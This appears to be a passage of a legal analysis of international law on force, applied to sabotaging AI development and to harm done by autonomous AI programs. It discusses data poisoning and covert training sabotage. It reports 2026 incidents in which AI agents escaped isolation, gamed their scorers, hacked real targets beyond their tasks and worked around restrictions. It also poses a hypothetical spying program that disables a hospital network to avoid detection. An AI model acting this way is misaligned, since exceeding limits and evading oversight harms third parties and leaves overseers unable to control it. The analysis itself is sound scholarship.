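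The proposal sets out a ladder of escalation that starts with spying on developers and moves up to covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or secretly degrading its training. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar ladder and suggests that such a standoff may be the default outcome if states do not cooperate.

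The closest legal analysis predates the proposal. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked in 2024 whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They thought data poisoning (tampering with the data an AI system learns from) was unlikely to be a use of force, but might still be unlawful intervention if the United States meant to dictate China's choices or deprive it of a protected right. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, considered a related case in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He concluded that a state does not use force merely by taking non-forcible steps to stop a rival from using AI-enabled force against it, which leaves open which steps are non-forcible.

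No lawyer appears to have applied Rule 69 to every step of the ladder, so we have to classify the steps using the manual's factors and states' positions.

Physical strikes that destroy equipment are easy to classify. On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, causing fires and power failures. Services were still disrupted eleven days later. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* examines the strikes under the law of armed conflict but does not address whether they breached the ban on force. Rule 69 compares cyber operations with non-cyber ones that amount to a use of force, and these strikes can serve as the comparison. If hackers disabled a data centre's cooling and the chips burned out, the damage would be comparable and the operation would be a use of force.

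Hendrycks and colleagues put stealing a model and cyberattacks that make chips fail more often on the same covert step of their proposal's ladder, but the law can treat the two differently. Stealing a model is espionage. An attack that makes chips fail by physically ruining them is a use of force, even if it is covert, provided the damage is more than trivial. The proposal compares covert sabotage with Stuxnet, which the Tallinn experts considered a use of force.

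Deleting a trained AI model damages no equipment. The model consists largely of numbers called weights, which developers obtain by running huge amounts of data through their computers for weeks or months. If the developer has a copy, the loss is an inconvenience. Otherwise, whether the deletion counts as a use of force depends on how a government treats data and loss of function. A government that takes a strict view would find no force because every machine still works. One that counts loss of function could point to whatever the model was doing, and its case would be much stronger if the model ran a power grid than if it was still an experiment. Economic loss is a weaker basis, since the Dutch and Danish examples concern harm to a national economy or financial system, and one company's loss would rarely be that large.

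**Poisoning data.** The immediate effect is again only a change to data, which supports Corn and Jensen's conclusion, but the later effects could be much worse. Klonowska's report describes how a poisoned language model can pass on errors when it writes code for other systems or informs important decisions. If State A poisons a model that it knows a hospital will use to set drug doses, and patients die, the deaths are the effects to compare with those of conventional force. If the model only gives poor answers and its developer withdraws it, there are no comparable effects.

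**Quietly spoiling a training run.** State A's hackers interfere with the training process so that the finished model turns out mediocre. The chips are undamaged, and the developer may blame its own engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps an attacker avoid detection. This sabotage closely resembles the attack on university research that Schmitt placed outside the ban on the use of force in 1999, and it probably falls outside the ban on most states' published positions too.

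### When the loss is strategic

These results would seem odd to a strategist. Suppose one attack burns out $10 million of chips, which the developer replaces within a month. Another spoils a training run and sets the developer's country back a year, during which its rival takes a lasting lead. The first attack is a use of force and the second probably is not, even though a government would rather suffer the first.

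Most of the manual's factors count against treating the sabotage of the training run as a use of force. The harm appears late, perhaps only when the rival pulls ahead. It is indirect, because the lead also depends on each side's talent, money and chips. It is very hard to measure, because nobody can observe the model the developer would otherwise have built. Only invasiveness clearly supports calling the sabotage force, along with military character if the project belongs to an army.

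A victim could answer that severity includes the effect on critical national interests, and that few interests are more critical than the balance of power. This is a serious argument, but it would also make some export bans a use of force. Refusing to sell advanced chips to a country can also set its AI developers back a year, and the Charter's drafters declined to treat economic pressure as force. To distinguish sabotage from an export ban, the victim would have to rely on the break-in, and breaking into a network without causing serious harm is not enough to make an operation a use of force.

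Rule 69 arguably gives the right answer here, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the operation is. The law has never treated every grave strategic loss as force, as Schmitt's example of the oil embargo illustrates. Extending the test to strategic setbacks would make it cover a great deal of ordinary rivalry between states. However, leaving the test unchanged gives states a legal reason to prefer subtle, hard-to-trace sabotage.

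Secrecy also makes the factors less useful for predicting how governments will react, because a government cannot react to sabotage it has not noticed. Klonowska's report warns that attacks on AI systems could go undetected for long periods. Whether an operation is lawful does not depend on its being detected, but until it is, the factors support little more than a guess about what the victim would have said.

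The Lieber Institute's *The Influence of Weaponry on the Jus ad Bellum* warns that escalation becomes more likely when adversaries disagree about when they may respond. For example, State A might regard deleting an AI model as minor sabotage, while State B regards it as a use of force. If State B also shares the American view that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defence, it may believe it can lawfully respond with missiles.

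### Threats and the claim of self-defence

Mutual assured AI malfunction relies on threats, and Article 2(4) forbids threats of force as well as force itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. A threat to poison a rival's data would probably not breach Article 2(4), because the poisoning would probably not be a use of force. A threat to bomb the rival's data centres would breach it unless the bombing would be lawful.

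Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage would be justified. They say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, that threatening to sabotage such a project is self-defence, and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. *Article XII* (If Anyone Builds It), part of a draft treaty against building superintelligence, similarly cites Article 51 of the UN Charter as a basis for pre-emptive action.

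The law as it stands does not support this. Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack, not an "act of war". According to Roscini, several scholars accept self-defence against an imminent attack, though others dispute even that. Force against a merely possible attack has no basis in Article 51 or in general state practice, and a project that might one day produce a dangerous weapon seems to belong in that category. Corn and Jensen likewise thought China's AI development extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack, even an imminent one. A treaty could help among its members, since a state can consent to action on its own territory, but they could not consent for a country that refused to join.

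The lack of a self-defence argument would matter less if states could rely on sabotage below the level of force, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that they can. Large AI projects may come to use so many AI systems to find and fix their security flaws that even a well-resourced state could not break in, and better surveillance may make covert sabotage unworkable. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile attack, which is a threat of force on any reading of the Charter.

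## When an AI system causes harm that nobody ordered

Suppose State A's intelligence service plants an AI program in the network of a hospital in State B to secretly copy politicians' medical records. When the hospital's engineers start tracing the intrusion, the program shuts down the network to stop them. Bedside monitors fail, and four patients die before the nurses realise anything is wrong. Nobody in State A ordered the shutdown or wanted it.

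If State A had ordered it, the four deaths would make it a use of force. Rule 69 compares consequences, but it does not settle whether a state must have intended them or how closely they must follow from its actions. Russell Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) examines both questions. One of its examples is a program much like this one, built to copy data, that starts deleting files or shutting down networks by itself.

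### Whose conduct it is

State B first has to attribute the operation to State A. This is a question of who acted, and it is separate from causation, which concerns what the act brought about. The main rules on attribution are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

An intelligence service is an organ of the state, so its conduct is attributed to the state even when its officers exceed their authority or ignore instructions. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, writes that a state remains responsible even when many engineers and contractors each built part of the system. In the hospital case, the conduct attributed to the state is the service's decision to deploy the program, so lawyers do not have to decide whether software can exceed its authority as an officer can.

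Attribution is less simple if State A hires a company to do the spying. A company that exercises governmental powers under State A's law is treated like a state organ, even when it exceeds its authority. If the company only acts on State A's instructions, attribution under the Commission's commentary depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Shutting down a hospital to protect a spying mission could be either, which may give states a reason to outsource such work.

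An independent hacking group acts for State A only if State A instructs, directs or controls it, or later adopts its conduct as its own. The required degree of control is high. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, despite extensive American support, because it did not find that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. State A could still be responsible for arming and training the group.

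### Whether a state must intend to use force

Some rules of international law are breached only if a state acted intentionally or negligently. Others impose objective responsibility, which means a state can be responsible without either. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the standard depends on the rule in question, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not mention intention.

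Most specialists think that force must be intentional in some sense, but they disagree about what the state must intend. On the narrowest view, the state must intend to hit the specific target it hits. A more popular view requires hostile intent, so the state must intend to use force against that particular country, even if it hits the wrong building there. On the broadest view, intending to use force against anyone is enough. State A meant only to spy, so it would escape responsibility on all three views, unless the shutdown was virtually certain, which some lawyers treat as a form of intention.

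Olivier Corten, who wrote *The Law Against War*, argues that using force means trying to make another state do something or refrain from it. Christian Henderson treats force as a kind of intervention, which requires coercion, and thinks it makes little sense to speak of unintentional coercion. Erin Pobjie is more cautious, finding in *Elements of 'Use of Force'*, a chapter of *Prohibited Force*, that the text of Article 2(4) strongly suggests a state must intend its action, but neither requires nor excludes an intended effect. State A intended to break into the network, so Pobjie's reading could cover the hospital case if the relevant action is launching the program, but not if it is the shutdown.

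Buchan argues for objective responsibility and answers several common arguments for requiring intention. One relies on the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy and so concerned deliberate war. Buchan replies that the Charter's ban is wider. He answers Henderson's argument by distinguishing the law on intervention, which forbids coercion, from the law on force, which forbids violence, whether or not it is coercive. Others point out that a threat of force must be intentional and that Article 2(4) bans threats and force together, but two bans in one sentence can have different conditions.

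Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* considers the law unclear but leans towards requiring intention. It notes that Article 2(4) prohibits force "against" a state, which suggests a deliberately chosen target. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court also asked whether Iran had aimed a missile and mines specifically at American ships. But that passage concerned armed attacks, which might require intention even if lesser uses of force do not. The text and the case law leave the question open, so both sides turn to how governments have reacted to mistakes.

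### The embassy, the airliner and the cyber statements

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map, killing several Chinese nationals. China protested that the bombing violated its sovereignty and the law on diplomatic relations, but did not expressly allege a breach of the ban on the use of force. Those who think a use of force requires hostile intent infer that China saw no such breach because the United States had meant to attack Yugoslavia.

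Buchan reads the Security Council's debate differently. China called the bombing an attack and a transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq alleged violations of the UN Charter. Buchan thinks such language about a bombing strongly indicates a breach of Article 2(4).

Neither inference is secure. No government cited Article 2(4), and Russia already regarded the whole NATO campaign as a breach of the Charter, so its complaint may not have concerned the embassy alone. Even if all three governments meant Article 2(4), the case would not establish objective responsibility. The United States intended to bomb something, and it had arguably been negligent, since reviews of the map in 1997 and 1998 missed the embassy's 1996 move. Buchan acknowledges both explanations but prefers objective responsibility because the three governments did not dwell on fault.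 The hospital case is harder because State A never meant to use force against anyone.

The second case is from 1988, when the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran told the International Court of Justice that the attack was deliberate. It added that even if the crew had misidentified the plane, the mistake would have been grossly negligent and reckless, and the shooting just as unlawful. Buchan takes this as support for the view that negligence is enough. Iran's argument does count against strictly requiring intention, but it gives little support to objective responsibility, because Iran made a point of alleging negligence. Iran also made the argument only as a fallback in litigation, and the Court never ruled on it because the two governments settled in 1996.

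Governments' recent statements on cyber operations give Buchan more support. Australia and New Zealand consider the "intended or reasonably expected" consequences of an operation, and the African Union also refers to expected effects. The word "or" means that an effect can count even if nobody intended it. Buchan found no published position that makes intention or negligence a condition, although the United States lists intent as one of several factors.

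Just Security replies that governments may have stayed silent because they reject a requirement of intention, have not made up their minds, or think the requirement too obvious to mention. They might also treat "reasonably expected" harm as recklessness or negligence. Their reactions to physical accidents give Buchan less support. On 29 May 2026 a drone that Romania identified as Russian struck an apartment building in the Romanian town of Galați and injured two people, perhaps after Ukrainian air defences had knocked it off course. Just Security found that no state had accused Russia of violating the ban on force over the strike. Governments have good reasons to avoid that accusation, which could draw NATO into the war.

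Buchan's reading fits the cyber statements better, but they are too few and too loosely worded to settle the matter. Buchan also argues that State B could rarely prove what officials in State A intended, so requiring intention would leave victims unprotected in the accidents that AI makes more likely. That gap is smaller than it looks, because State B could still claim reparations for a violation of its sovereignty.

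### When several attacks would each have been enough

Even under objective responsibility, a state is responsible only for harm it caused. The usual test for factual causation, the "but for" test, is whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct. The hospital case easily meets this test, because the shutdown would not have happened without the program.

The test fails when several attacks would each have done the damage alone. In Buchan's example, several states separately attack State B's military communications. Each attacker can truthfully argue that the network would have failed without its attack, so none is a factual cause. This could happen more often if several states' AI systems find the same flaw at about the same time.

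Some scholars would ask instead whether the attack was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Without the other attacks, State A's attack and the flaw it exploited would still be enough to disable the network, but the flaw alone would not, so State A's attack is a cause. The same reasoning applies to every other attacker. This solution is sensible, but Buchan finds little sign that international courts or states have adopted it.

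Deliberate attackers might still be responsible if an attempt to use force can breach Article 2(4) without causing harm. Just Security argues that it can, while Pobjie's chapter finds state practice too mixed for a firm conclusion. State A would not be responsible for the hospital program on this basis, because it was not attempting to use force.

### Three standards of legal causation

A state's conduct can be a factual cause of very remote events, so the law also needs a limit on responsibility. This limit is called legal causation, and Article 2(4) gives no standard for it. Buchan therefore draws on cases about reparations, in which courts decide which losses a state must pay for, and on the language governments use about cyber operations.

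Norway treats directness as an important indicator of force. The International Court of Justice required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" for reparations in the 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* case. Pobjie explains that directness depends on the number of intermediate steps, not the time that passes. In the hospital case, the program reacts to the engineers, the network goes down, the monitors stop, and then patients die. On a strict view, that is too many steps. A more lenient lawyer could treat the program's choice as part of State A's operation, but the deaths would still follow indirectly from the loss of monitoring.

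Since 2012, the United States has asked whether death, injury or significant destruction "proximately result" from a cyber operation. This standard can cover indirect harm that is close enough to the operation. State B would stress that patients died within minutes of the shutdown, and State A would stress that nobody had ordered the shutdown. The word "proximate" does not settle which state is right, and Buchan objects that lawyers end up drawing arbitrary lines.

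Australia, New Zealand and the African Union support a test of reasonable foreseeability in their position papers, and Buchan and Marques both favour it. The Tallinn experts apply it to armed attacks. The test is whether a reasonable state in the acting state's position would have foreseen that forcible effects would follow in the ordinary course of events. What the acting state's officials actually believed does not matter. In Buchan's example, a surveillance drone crashes in another country. The state that sent it is responsible if it ignored a forecast of heavy rain and strong winds, but not if the forecast was good and a freak storm brought the drone down.

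Under this standard, the hospital case depends on what State A could have learned about its program. If the program had disabled systems in trials whenever someone started tracing it, a reasonable state would have expected it to do so again, and the danger of shutting down a hospital's network is obvious. If it had instead withdrawn from every network in thorough trials, State A could argue that the shutdown was an unforeseeable accident. Foreseeability is the most useful of the three standards because a government lawyer can apply it before the operation starts.

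### When a third party interferes

If State C hijacks the program inside the hospital's network and uses it to shut the network down, State A is still a factual cause, because State C would otherwise have had no program to hijack. Under the directness standard, State A is probably not responsible, since State C's act adds another step. The proximity standard could again support either answer.

Foreseeability depends on whether State A should have expected the interference. Buchan would hold State A responsible if it knew that an outsider could take over the program, or if someone had already done so on an earlier mission. If State A had tested the program to industry standards and it had withstood such attacks before, State C's act would be a new and independent cause and would break the chain of causation. Marques leaves less room for this excuse because security specialists have already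 documented data poisoning and evasion attacks, which trick an AI system into misreading what it observes. On this view, only highly sophisticated or unprecedented tampering might break the chain.

An innocent mistake does not necessarily break the chain of causation either. Buchan imagines a technician at a nuclear facility who accidentally releases a state's hidden malware onto the internet. The state would be responsible for the harm the malware then does in other countries, even if it had taken reasonable steps to contain the malware, because such an escape is foreseeable.

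State C can also be responsible, since any reasonable state would foresee the danger of shutting down a hospital's network. Responsibility is less clear when interference has an unexpected result. If State C jams a drone to cut its radio link and the drone crashes into a village, Buchan would hold State C responsible only if a reasonable state would have expected the crash. Just Security separately analyzed the case of Ukrainian drones that Russian interference had diverted into the Baltic states. It attributed the incursions to Russia and considered it legally irrelevant that the drones were Ukrainian.

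William Boothby discusses a similar problem under the law of armed conflict for the Lieber Institute. If a state takes complete control of an enemy weapon and uses it to cause harm, there is a strong argument that it has become the attacker. If it merely deflects the weapon, the state that fired it probably remains the attacker. By analogy, State C is more clearly responsible for the harm than it would be if it had crudely tried to jam the program instead of hijacking it.

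### Answering for an unpredictable system

Buchan's most demanding conclusion is that when a state deploys an AI system without adequate training and testing, almost all the resulting effects are reasonably foreseeable. Buchan applies the same reasoning to a program that develops an ability to attack that its developer never gave it. In Buchan's view, a state should not deploy such a program unless it is reasonably confident of how the program will behave. If it deploys the program without that confidence, it is responsible for any resulting force.

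This comes close to the strict liability that Buchan rejects, under which a state would answer for all the harm it causes in fact. Buchan describes advanced AI systems as "unpredictable by design" and warns that developers wrongly believe they can predict them. If so, no state could be reasonably confident, and nearly every accident would count as foreseeable. Buchan also relaxes the test. At first, a reasonable state must have been able to foresee that force would result in the ordinary course of events, but for unpredictable systems the potential for force is enough, and almost any capable system has that potential.

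*Drones Over Europe* objects that a foreseeability test would cover too much. Russia knows that Ukrainian defences sometimes deflect its drones towards other countries, so each launch might count as a use of force against Russia's neighbours. Ukraine could face the same charge when it fires air defence missiles near a border to protect its own civilians. Buchan can partly answer this objection, because a launch that harms nobody is not a use of force on Buchan's account. But a defensive missile that strayed and killed someone could be, and governments have been reluctant to call such accidents uses of force.

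The best reply to the charge of strict liability is to treat harm as foreseeable only if adequate testing would have revealed the risk. A state could not then benefit from refusing to test, because the law would treat it as knowing what the tests would have shown. It also would not be responsible for a failure that no reasonable test could have predicted, the equivalent of a freak storm. The standard would still be stricter than negligence, since a state that discovered a serious risk, took every reasonable precaution and went ahead would be responsible if the harm occurred. Responsibility would be hard to prove, however, because the injured state would seldom see the test results for a secret program, and no treaty defines adequate testing for one.

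### The incidents of 2026

Buchan understood that technology had not yet reached the point where a program exceeds its task in this way, but by 2026 it had. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills that July. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and they were looking for ways to fool the software that scored them. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

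The incident differs somewhat from Buchan's example. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack something, and they exceeded limits on whom to attack rather than acquiring an ability nobody had given them. But a general-purpose AI model can both copy files and disable a network, so a spying program built on one may be able to attack from the start.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases. Anthropic's model Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

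Neither the break-in nor Anthropic's cases were a use of force. Private companies were running the agents for their own purposes, and nothing suggests that a government directed them, so the agents' conduct cannot be attributed to a state. METR studied the agents' behaviour rather than the losses at Hugging Face, but a break-in of this kind is comparable to a bombing only if it leads to much graver harm. The American government websites raise a further problem, because Article 2(4) concerns force between states and Anthropic is an American company.

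The first of these reasons does not apply to every incident of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government. In 9 of 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assigned hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. Attribution to the United Kingdom would be straightforward. The incident was not a use of force because its reported effects were nothing like those of an armed attack.

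These incidents matter more for future cases because they change what a reasonable state should foresee. The institute's result is especially relevant to an intelligence service, which would probably also remove safeguards that stop a model from hacking. The rate of 9 in 43 comes from one model in one exercise and does not predict how another program will behave, but it is high enough that a careful state would test for the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one precaution, an automatic filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

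At the end of 2026, State A would therefore struggle to argue that nobody could have expected its program to exceed its instructions. It could still argue that the known incidents did little damage, so a reasonable state would have foreseen a minor intrusion but not four deaths. That argument is weak for a program in a hospital, where even a brief loss of the network can endanger patients, though it would be plausible for one copying files in a tax office.
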